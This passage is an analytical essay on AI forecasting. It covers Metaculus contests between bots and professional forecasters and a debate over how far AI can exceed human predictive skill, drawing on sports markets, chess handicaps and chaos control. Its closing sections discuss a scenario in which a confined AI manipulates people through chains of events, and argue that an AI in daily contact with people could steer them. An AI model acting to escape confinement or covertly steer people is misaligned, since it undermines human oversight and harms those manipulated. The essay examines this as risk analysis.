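Metaculus has run the kind of contest Hatch asks for, though with its own professional forecasters, the Pros, rather than Good Judgment's superforecasters. It chooses the Pros for their records on its site. In spring 2026, ten Pros and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus picked the bots for their results on other questions, so that a bot couldn't get into the team through luck on the shared ones. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't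 see the Pros' forecasts.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 50% and the Pros 60%, the bots score −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The third column below converts the average score into how far the bots' probabilities fell short of the Pros' (as a geometric average).

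| Season | Bots' average score | Shortfall in probability | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros were still ahead, but their lead was small enough that it could easily be luck. When Metaculus ranked every forecaster individually, human Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

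These are the fairest comparisons so far, but they cover only short-range questions. The human forecasts may also include some help from AI, because top forecasters already use it for research. Metaculus also has some stake in the results, since it now offers its own AI forecasting tool, Autocast, which Hanania demonstrated with one of its directors in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

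People and AI systems also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Metaculus's forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. A bot won it on 5 September, the first time an AI had won the Cup, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

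Luck plays a large part in a contest of fifty questions. Partway through the summer, Alexander found that only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, while one of Preseen's entries had fallen to 40th. Several AI systems placing near the top is better evidence of skill than a single AI winner, though systems that use the same models may also get lucky on the same questions.

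### What trading profits can show

Some developers point to the money their systems have made. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September. FutureSearch also claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

These people sell forecasts, and people whose bots lost money have little reason to tell a journalist. Luck can also produce big winners. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes nearly 16 doublings. If a million people each bet all their money on each of 16 fair coin tosses, about 15 of them would win all 16. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket.

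Few people bet that recklessly, so Preseen's developer probably had a real advantage, but it may have been speed rather than better judgement. A program can check hundreds of markets a week and buy wherever the price doesn't yet reflect the news. A careful person might spot the same mistakes but take hours over each. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his success because his system had already made the easy profits.

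### Stronger models under the same instructions

Metaculus's own bots are a cleaner test of whether more capable models forecast better, because they use the same prompt and mostly differ only in the model. Metaculus ran 65 of them in spring 2026 and scored each against the rest. Zero was average, and a score of 10 meant giving the actual outcomes roughly 10% more probability than the other bots did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, came first with 11.3. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at the same setting, and the older o3 scored 8.5. All three are strong models, and the differences between their scores are within the margin of error.

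The relationship is clearer over a longer period. Alexander reports that the best models have gained about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected from the trend that AI could overtake its community's combined forecast by April 2026 and its Pros by mid-2027. The first date was slightly early, since the best model was still approaching the community's level in May. The trend is for plain models with a simple prompt, which explains why the date for the Pros is later than the contest results might suggest.

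But when AI systems improve at other tasks, their forecasts don't always improve promptly. From mid-2024 to mid-2025, companies released models that were much better at mathematics and programming, yet the bot team did no better against the Pros. Metaculus notes that the results were so noisy that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. The gap then almost disappeared within a year.

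Metaculus tested 33 features for a correlation with bots' scores among the independent bot makers who answered its spring survey. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. It wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model, so names and release dates are a rough substitute for a measure of scale.

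### What scaffolds and extra computing add

In 2025, Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, or about eight points at 0.9 points a month. Several developers told Alexander that this estimate was too low. His own figure in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* is lower, with plain models about six months behind specialised systems.

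Scaffolding mattered less when models were weaker. A plain Metaculus bot won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second out of 96 in the next one. The best plain Metaculus bot came 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, just outside the top 10% both times. Metaculus concluded from its autumn survey that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everybody uses a leading model.

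Some of the apparent benefit of scaffolds may come from newer models. Metaculus kept its bots unchanged through the spring season, while other entrants could upgrade theirs. Its best bot ran GPT-5.1, but nine of the ten highest-placed survey respondents had used GPT-5.4.

More computing per question also helps, at least when the model uses it to reason for longer. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and the higher setting did better every time. If the setting made no difference, that would happen once in 256 trials, or somewhat more often because all the bots answered the same questions. Three of the pairs show how much the gain can vary:

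| Model | Standard | More reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

Another way to spend computing is to repeat the forecast and average the answers. This helps less than averaging people whose errors are independent, because runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each run's error has a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the average of n runs has an expected squared error of

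s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose s is 0.2 and ρ is 0.6. One run adds 0.040 to the expected Brier score, averaging five runs adds 0.027, and averaging a hundred adds 0.024. Averaging five models from different companies, with a correlation of 0.3, would add 0.018. In this example, five different models are better than any number of runs of one model.

For averaging to help, the models also have to be good. Against the Pros in spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12. The extra bots lowered the quality of the forecasts more than averaging improved it.

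### Finding facts and judging what they mean

An AI system can forecast better than people either by finding out more about the present or by drawing better conclusions from the same facts. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says AI's main advantage is its research. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

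Metaculus's experiments don't fit that account neatly. Metaculus tested one model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven research setups, one of which provided no research. Most of the setups scored too closely to tell apart, and even having no research wasn't clearly worse than using Metaculus's usual news service. In the tests of longer reasoning, scores improved even though the news service stayed the same, so at least some of the gain seems to come from using the information better. But those bots read only a summary from one search, which isn't much like a scaffold that can spend half an hour searching and following up on what it finds.

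On ForecastBench's market questions, the most useful fact is the price, which summarises what many other people think. These are the indices that Dominus calculated for August 2026:

| Forecast | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| The institute's plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's plain models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
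| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The plain models had no search tools, so nearly all their information about current events came from the market price. Having the price greatly improved their forecasts, but copying it would have improved them more. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. A system that looked up the newest price and copied it would score 72.3, so a fresher price alone can't explain Cassi's result.

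Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to have added information beyond the price. Dominus treats the evidence for both as relatively strong because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for ranking high on many of the same questions, and the top entry of 527 was probably lucky as well as good.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It finds that over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models added almost no information to the market price and larger models added no more than smaller ones, while the superforecasters added much more. If that is right, some of the models' apparent progress on market questions comes from using the price better.

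The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions and found that it matched the market but did not beat it. In its account of the test, Good Judgment emphasises that the system relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system briefly fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 90% would have scored only 0.01 worse on the Brier score, and Good Judgment chose the example.

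Conditional questions depend less on finding facts. They ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found around 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind superforecasters in 2026.

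Researchers can check a conditional forecast against real events only if its condition comes true, so the institute is also using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times. They can then compare an AI system's probabilities with how often each outcome occurs, which nobody can do with an election.

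## How much better than the best humans could a forecaster be?

On short-range questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. How much further AI can improve depends on how much of the remaining error is reducible. AI will level off at or just above the human level if people have already removed nearly all the reducible error, but otherwise it could keep improving until it is far ahead. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI can get far ahead.

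### The claim that people are near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the first outcome. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people should treat AI like earlier powerful technologies, such as electricity. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly humans working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

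They think computers beat people at chess because people are slow, and that few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. They also think most of the remaining error on many other tasks is irreducible. They accept that people have minor failings, such as poor calibration, and say it is unclear how much the prediction should allow for these.

Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected them for the best possible Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that human ability comes from tools and training rather than biology. They added that they don't regard the irreducible error as fixed. For example, better polling makes elections easier to forecast, and forecasters can learn to use the polls better. They claim that a trained team with fairly simple software can extract almost all the predictive information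 in the available data.

This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. If the human team can use any software it likes, it can copy the AI's forecast and never lose. According to the essay, a person working with a chess computer can hardly do better than defer to it, so by this standard computers haven't beaten people at chess either. The prediction is only worth testing if "simple automated tools" excludes a strong AI forecaster, and if somebody specifies beforehand how large a lead would be "meaningful".

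It also doesn't extend to superintelligence, which the two consider incoherent as people usually describe it. They say they don't know what will follow the advanced AI their essay describes.

### Football, baseball and films

The best-known evidence for a low ceiling is *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compares the accuracy of prediction markets with that of simple methods. It uses American sport and films because these produce many outcomes and have large, well-established markets.

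For football, they built two simple models. The first always gives the home team a 58% chance of winning, the rate at which home teams have won in the past. The second starts from 58% and adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors have won 8, the second model gives the home team 58% + (75% − 50%)/2, or 70.5%. They built similar models for baseball.

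For films, the simplest guess was that every film would earn the average amount in its opening weekend, $8.1 million. The better model used the number of screens showing the film and web searches for it in the week before. The table shows each method's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

| Forecast | Simplest guess | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin in more than 7,000 football games, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
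| Probability that the home team wins, in nearly 20,000 baseball games | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Opening takings of 97 films, on a logarithmic scale | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The Las Vegas betting market was only 3% more accurate than the simple football model. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money, was 6% more accurate than the film model. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the model and 6.7 for the average.

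Polls did well too. In one, Goel and colleagues paid people three cents for each football prediction, accurate or not, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. The poll's typical error in estimating the home team's chance of winning was 0.47, against 0.46 for the markets. The researchers concluded that two or three numbers contain nearly all the predictive power in these fields, and that "there may be rather severe limits to prediction".

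When several methods score about the same, they may all be near the limit, or they may all lack the same information. Teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used very different methods but made similar forecasts, and interviewers later found facts that no team had seen. A betting market is less likely to miss such facts, because anyone who knows about a hidden injury can profit by betting on it. Goel and colleagues also tried correcting the football market's forecasts for which teams were playing, but this didn't improve them. Neither point shows how well someone could predict with much better information about the players.

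### Reeves against Alexander

Reeves draws a broader conclusion in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather, so he expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. (His footnote about an actual superintelligence leaves the longer run open.)

Reeves doesn't find this reassuring about AI in general, because he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things. Alexander treats forecasting as a test of whether AI can go far beyond people at messy real-world tasks. Reeves replies that forecasting is more like Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so nobody can be better at it than anyone else. If he is right, a plateau in forecasting would be little evidence of a plateau at other tasks.

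His comparison with the weather is too pessimistic for many political questions. Day-to-day weather normally can't be predicted a month ahead, but superforecasters still had useful skill 300 days ahead, and nuclear specialists did much better than other people when forecasting 25 years ahead.

Alexander's reply starts from the same football results. Knowing the two teams' records reduces the typical error by 0.8 points, and using the market reduces it by another 0.4, half as much. The market's gain looks small as a percentage because most of the error remains with either method.

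Goel and colleagues had anticipated his other objection, that leagues keep their teams evenly matched. They looked separately at games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 and one that had lost at least 9, which were 37% of the total. In these games the simplest guess's error rose to 15.1 points, while the simple model's was 13.5 and the Las Vegas market's was 13.2. The teams' records were therefore more useful in uneven games, but the market's lead over a model that used them was no larger.

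Alexander isn't convinced, because forecasters do much better on geopolitics than on football. The football markets' typical error of 0.46 squares to a Brier score of about 0.21, which is 0.04 better than always saying 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the professional forecasters are 0.13 better than always saying 50%.

So the limits found in football don't carry over to geopolitics. But the 0.13 isn't all skill, since some questions are easy for everyone. Alexander's example is whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. Suppose half the questions on a site are about events that everyone knows have a 2% chance of happening, and the other half are coin flips. Anyone could then score about 0.135, which is 0.115 better than always saying 50%, without any special ability.

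If the professionals score 0.13 better than 0.25, their average score is 0.12, so even a perfect forecaster could improve on it by only 0.12. The dispute is about how much of this error is reducible, and we can't determine that from the football results or the Metaculus scores.

Alexander also asked an AI coding tool to repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets from Polymarket and Kalshi. The tool reported almost the same results, although these markets are far larger than those of 2010. He couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the results, but if they are right, they support Reeves, at least on sport.

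### Three estimates of the ceiling

To estimate the highest possible score, Alexander assumes that AI's eventual lead over the best people will be as large as some earlier advance. He uses a version of Metaculus's scoring scale on which the best AI systems score about 30, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He calls his three comparisons anchors:

1. AI will beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models in the 2010 study. This gives a score of 56.
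2. AI will beat Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals. This gives 65.
3. The best human forecasters are as far from the limit as the best human chess players are from perfect play. This gives 85.

He then imagines an event that a prediction market puts at 50% and that does happen. He estimates that, on average, an AI with a score of 56 would have given it 54%, one with 65 would have given it 56%, and one with 85 would have given it 62%.

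These averages are easier to judge as Brier scores. Suppose the AI is well calibrated, and that its probabilities f for events the market puts at 50% have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of V. The average of f² is then 0.25 + V. Events with a higher f happen more often, in proportion to f, so the AI's average probability for the events that happen is

(0.25 + V)/0.5 = 0.5 + 2V.

Its expected Brier score is the average of f(1 − f), which is

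0.5 − (0.25 + V) = 0.25 − V.

So if the average is 62%, V is 0.06 and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The last column below shows the AI's forecasts if it used only two probabilities, each half the time.

| Anchor | Average for events that happen | V | Brier score | Example forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 54% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 36% or 64% |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 56% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 33% or 67% |
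| Chess | 62% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 26% or 74% |

On questions where the market odds are even, an AI at the lowest anchor would pick the right side 64% of the time, and one at the highest anchor would do so about 74% of the time.

We can check the first anchor without the Metaculus scale. A forecaster who always says 50% has a typical error of 0.5. Reducing that by 3% to 6%, the markets' advantage in the 2010 study, gives a Brier score between 0.235 and 0.221. That corresponds to an average probability of 53% to 56% for events that happen, which agrees with Alexander's 54%. Since this anchor comes from Reeves's own study, 54% is also a reasonable reading of what he means by "slightly superhuman". He and Alexander disagree mainly about whether AI will do much better than that.

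The second anchor depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. The team's published record suggests 50, but Alexander describes the page as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. A score of 50 puts the team 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15 gives a ceiling of 65. With a score of 40, the lead is only 5 points and the ceiling falls to 45, which is below the first anchor.

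Alexander also has doubts about the scale. A point near the bottom represents more progress than one near the top, and he roughly estimated several of the reference scores with help from AI. The conversion to percentages also looks odd. The forecasters in his imaginary market score between 35 and 50, so an AI scoring 85 would be roughly three quarters of the way from their scores to a perfect 100. Yet an average of 62% is only about a quarter of the way from 50% to certainty. Toss-up questions may be harder than most, which would explain some of the difference, but he doesn't show the calculation.

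### What chess can and can't tell us

The third anchor produces by far the highest ceiling, so it deserves the most scrutiny. Alexander measures the gap between people and computers at chess by the handicap that makes a game even. A one-pawn advantage was once enough for the best humans to win, but computers can now give up about 2.4 pawns. He rounds this to three, which he says is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then triples the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals to get the ceiling.

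Recent results suggest that the handicap is already larger than three pawns, at least in fast games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has versions that start without a particular piece. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches between the program and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players. Nakamura lost 14–2 when the program gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. When it gave up its queen, he could only draw the match, which was played at bullet chess, the fastest form of the game.

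Less extreme speeds give similar results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says the program beats grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games when it plays without a rook, and that a person needs nearly the strength of an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when it plays without a queen. Levy Rozman, an international master, won such a match 3–2, according to Kaufman in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

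The anchor stops making sense if we replace three pawns with five. Samotsvety scores 50 and the professionals score 35, a difference of 15 points. Five times that is 75 points, which would put the ceiling above 100, the score of a perfect forecaster. So pawns evidently don't convert into forecasting points this way.

A handicap also measures the program's skill at causing mistakes, as well as the distance from perfect play. Sadler, an English grandmaster, writes that in these games finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The program often sacrifices even more material to create chances of winning. A player who is a rook ahead should beat it with accurate play, so it wins by leading people into mistakes, which they make more often when short of time. This skill wouldn't help an election forecaster, who has no opponent to confuse.

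Chess also differs from forecasting because it involves no chance or hidden information. Enough computation could in principle remove all uncertainty about the best chess move, but no amount could remove all uncertainty from forecasting. Some of Alexander's early readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, since a program can practise against itself millions of times. He answered that this affects how easily AI can reach the limit, not how far people are from it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the role of chance.

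Chess shows that the best humans can be much further from the limit of performance than their results against one another suggest. But we can't infer from chess whether this is true of forecasters, or how large the gap is.

### Better reasoning or better data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that better reasoning has limited potential by itself. The paper is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that an AI might rapidly become superintelligent by redesigning itself. Benthall points out that such an AI would have to become better at prediction, and models prediction with Bayes' rule:

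P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D).

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability that the forecaster gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely they are overall. The result, P(H|D), is the probability the forecaster should give the hypothesis after seeing the data. Benthall considers four ways to improve it:

- **Accuracy.** A forecaster can calculate more precisely, but can't do better than the exact answer.
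- **Speed.** Better programs help only until they reach the limits of the hardware.
- **The prior.** A forecaster has no basis for improving it except by learning from data.
- **Data.** There is no obvious limit, but the forecaster has to collect data from the world.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, then finds a clue that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the chance to 80%. A more intelligent forecaster with the same prior and the same clue will also say 80%, and can only improve on it by finding another clue. Benthall adds that more data can make a prediction worse if the sample is biased, even when the reasoning is correct.

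The argument shows that reasoning has limits, but not that people are close to them. Benthall's ideal forecaster starts with a probability for every hypothesis. Real forecasters consider only a few, so they can improve by thinking of a new one that fits the old data better. Similarly, neural networks learned to forecast the weather from 40 years of records, a period experts had thought far too short.

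The need for data is also more of a delay than a permanent limit. A superintelligence could get missing data by designing new instruments or working out which questions to ask people, though it would still have to wait for some of the results.

Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that reality contains a great deal of detail beyond human understanding, and that more sophisticated AI will find patterns in it. He says a system trained to predict the results of drug trials, for example, might find a method that all the world's biologists have missed. He expects AI forecasts to become both more accurate and harder for people to follow.

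Schwarz admits that he can't prove this, and his company sells forecasts. He also says that human superforecasters tend to disagree with him and to think their own methods are nearly optimal. However, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten who claims to be a superforecaster accepts that a limit exists but thinks superforecasters probably haven't reached it.

His company's experience so far mostly supports the importance of data. He estimates that more than 80% of forecasting work is researching the present and reasoning about checkable facts. FutureSearch's early systems usually went wrong because they had the current facts wrong. But the company also found that a good general-purpose AI model missed political motives that a human expert would notice, such as a president's need to pass a bill before a conference to save face.

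### What a small lead would be worth

Suppose the AI at the lowest anchor gives one side of a question a 64% chance, in a market where each side costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it wins. A contract on that side is worth 64 cents on average, so buying it brings an expected profit of 14 cents, or 28%. This helps explain why Gardner (2026) writes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that somebody whose forecasts are consistently a few per cent better than most people's can make billions on the stock market.

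Much of the profit may disappear in practice. A professional high-speed trader who commented on Astral Codex Ten points out that traders face fees, disputes over the rules and a gap between buying and selling prices. If each side of the question costs 65 cents to buy, the same forecaster loses money. Competitors with similar systems would also soon move the price.

Outside the markets, the value of a better forecast depends on the decision. Goel and colleagues doubt that an improvement of a few per cent would matter much in politics or business, where decisions are fairly rare and depend on many things besides the forecast. For example, a government that will act only if the chance of war exceeds 90% will do the same thing whether its adviser says 36%, 50% or 64%. A company that will launch a product if it has a better than even chance of success would launch at 64%, but not at 36% or 50%.

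Alexander thinks even four percentage points would be exciting. He usually knows roughly how likely an event is, and looks at a market to see whether the chance is nearer 55% or 75%. He also expects a better forecaster to design better policies and notice dangers that nobody has thought to ask about. Those abilities could matter more than a better Brier score, which doesn't measure them.

### What would settle the dispute

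In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction should look clearly right or wrong within two years. Two years seems reasonable for testing their claim but too short for finding the ceiling on forecasting skill. If the best AI systems start at 30 and gain 0.9 points a month, they will reach about 52 in two years, well ahead of professional forecasters but still short of the lowest anchor. That result wouldn't show whether the ceiling was 56, 85 or somewhere else. At that rate, AI would take about five years to reach 85.

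Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, set an earlier deadline, giving a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. They would count either a win over superforecasters working without AI or a better Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus on a representative set of questions. This is an easier test than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which allows the people to work in teams and use simple tools. In Metaculus's latest contest before the deadline, the scores of the human team and the bots were still too close to tell which was better.

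A convincing test would provide the equal conditions that Hatch asks for, specify which tools the people could use, and hide market prices. Good Judgment notes that when an earlier model, GPT-4.5, was given market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

The test would need many questions. Suppose the human team says 50% every time, and the AI gives the example forecasts in the table of anchors. To have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant lead for the AI, the organisers would need about 360 questions at the first anchor, 230 at the second and 100 at the third. Metaculus's spring contest had 99. The organisers would need more if the outcomes were related, for example if many depended on the same war.

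A plateau at the human level would be harder to interpret. AI systems might stop improving because nothing more is predictable, or because they all learn from human writing and read the same news. The case for a true limit on prediction would be stronger if systems built in very different ways, with much better data, all stopped at about the same score.

It would therefore help to run the contest twice, first with a fixed set of information and then with each side free to gather its own. A clear win for AI in the first contest would show that people had been missing something in the information they had. If AI won only the second, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people make nearly full use of their data, but a forecaster able to collect more data could still predict far better than people do.

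## Can a superior mind steer what it cannot predict?

Forecasting contests test how well people predict events they don't influence, but owners usually influence what their pets do. An owner who has no idea which way a dog would run from an open garden can put up a fence to keep it in.

Suppose that, without a fence, the dog has a 60% chance of still being in the garden in ten minutes. Even a perfect forecaster then expects a Brier score of 0.24. With a fence, the chance rises to 99% and the owner can expect a score of about 0.01, despite being no better at predicting dogs. In the formula p(1 − p) + (f − p)², better forecasting reduces the second term, but the fence reduces the first by changing p. The owner still can't predict which corner of the garden the dog will be in, but probably doesn't need to.

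This is the main reply to the limits on prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' essay argues that intelligence is less about predicting the world than about acting to make the intended outcomes more likely. An owner does this in four ways:

1. **Restrict the options.** A fence or a leash rules out the worst outcomes, and training makes others rare.
2. **Observe often.** The owner looks out of the window every few minutes.
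3. **Correct early.** It is easier to call a dog back when it first turns towards the road than when it is chasing a squirrel across it.
4. **Prepare for several outcomes.** A name tag helps whichever way the dog runs.

Regular feeding times, like a fence, make it easier to predict where a cat will be. An owner who serves dinner at six every day can be fairly sure where the cat will be at six, however it spends the afternoon.

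### Catching the ball

Good pinball players also avoid having to predict far ahead. They catch the ball on a flipper to bring it to rest, so the uncertainty from earlier bounces no longer matters and they have to predict only the next second or so.

A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that a player should focus on the places where nearby paths separate, such as the point on a disk where one ball goes left and another goes right. A player who knows these places can keep the ball away from them without measuring its position perfectly. Someone who only watches the ball would need ever finer measurements to predict its path.

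### Small pushes at the right moment

Physicists have a more exact version of this idea. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, start from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns. If the system were exactly on one of these patterns it would repeat it forever, but the slightest error carries it away. Their method has four stages:

1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of the repeating patterns and choose a useful one.
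2. Wait until the system comes close to that pattern by itself.
3. Measure how far off it is, and slightly adjust something that affects it, such as a voltage, to bring it back.
4. Measure and adjust again on every cycle.

The controller doesn't need to know the system's equations, because the recordings show how the system responds to small changes. Within months, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system at will between two repeating patterns.

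The rule that multiplies a number by 4 and drops the whole-number part shows how this works. One third is a repeating pattern, since four thirds minus one is one third again. But a number that starts at 0.34 goes to 0.36, 0.44 and 0.76. A controller that may add or subtract up to 0.02 after each step can return the number to one third whenever it is within 0.005 of it. If the number is a distance e above one third, the rule takes it to 4e above, and the controller subtracts 4e, which is at most 0.02. If the number is below one third, the controller adds 4e instead.

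The number is that close to one third only 1% of the time, so the average wait is somewhat over a hundred steps. Halving the permitted push doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues tested a similar relationship on a chaotic rule with two variables. Their formula implies that halving the push in that case makes the wait about 2.3 times as long.

Control needs much less precision than long-range prediction. If the controller can measure the number to within 0.001, a forecast is useful for only about four steps. But with the same precision and pushes of up to 0.02, the controller can keep the number within 0.004 of one third indefinitely. Each push leaves a small error, which the controller measures and corrects at the next step before it grows.

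The controller also has to act quickly. If every push arrives one step late, the controller must forecast where the number will be by then, and the instrument has to be four times as precise to do the same job. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) developed a method that calculates each push one or more cycles in advance, for systems that move faster than a controller can measure and respond.

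A large random disturbance can also knock the system out of the controller's reach, and the controller then has to wait for the system to return. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, a noisy system stayed near the chosen pattern most of the time but occasionally left it, less often when there was less noise.

Better prediction can shorten the wait. *The control of chaos*, a review of the field, discusses how to bring a system to a chosen state instead of waiting for it to arrive. The same sensitivity that makes long-range forecasts fail also lets a small push have a large effect. In the multiply-by-4 example, a push of 0.02 grows to 1.28 in three steps, which is more than the whole range, so a controller who can forecast those steps accurately enough can reach one third almost at once.

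This is limited evidence about people. Small pushes can only keep a system close to something it already does, and a country, unlike a simple physical system, may never return to nearly the same state. The control also ends when the pushes stop. On the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' essay, one commenter suggests calling chaotic systems "steerable", and another replies that a system can no longer be controlled once the controller loses contact with it.

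That difference matters for some stories about AI. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that changes somebody's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events no human could understand. The AI makes no corrections after the remark, so its plan depends on forecasting people's behaviour in detail over a long period. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that such a plan would work, but a much weaker reason to doubt the influence of an AI that talks to the same people every day and sees how they respond.

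### Knowing who will win

A person playing against the chess program Stockfish is in the pet's position and can predict the winner but not Stockfish's moves. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that predicting those moves would take a player at least as good as Stockfish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* uses the example of former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". A novice trying to guess either man's next move can only name the best move the novice can find, so the guess is the same for both. Knowing that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change that guess, but it changes the novice's forecast of who will win.

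How confident that forecast should be depends on the gap in strength. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest chess rating any human has reached as 2882, and says the best programs are above 3600. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is D points stronger can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 718 points gives about 98%. This is only a rough guide, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

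A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that coin tosses also have an unpredictable course and a predictable result. Nobody can foresee each toss, but about half of a large number will be heads. Unlike the coins, though, Stockfish can adjust to interference. If someone turns over some of the coins that landed heads, nothing restores the total. Stockfish will search for another way to win after losing a pawn, and against an ordinary player it will probably find one.

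Predicting an agent's results therefore requires some knowledge of its aims and its power. Everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win, but someone who knew only that a superintelligence would get what it wanted could predict very little about what would happen. Results also depend on the opponent. Nakamura could draw a match against a program that gave up its queen, and it is hard to predict the winner when a program plays a copy of itself.

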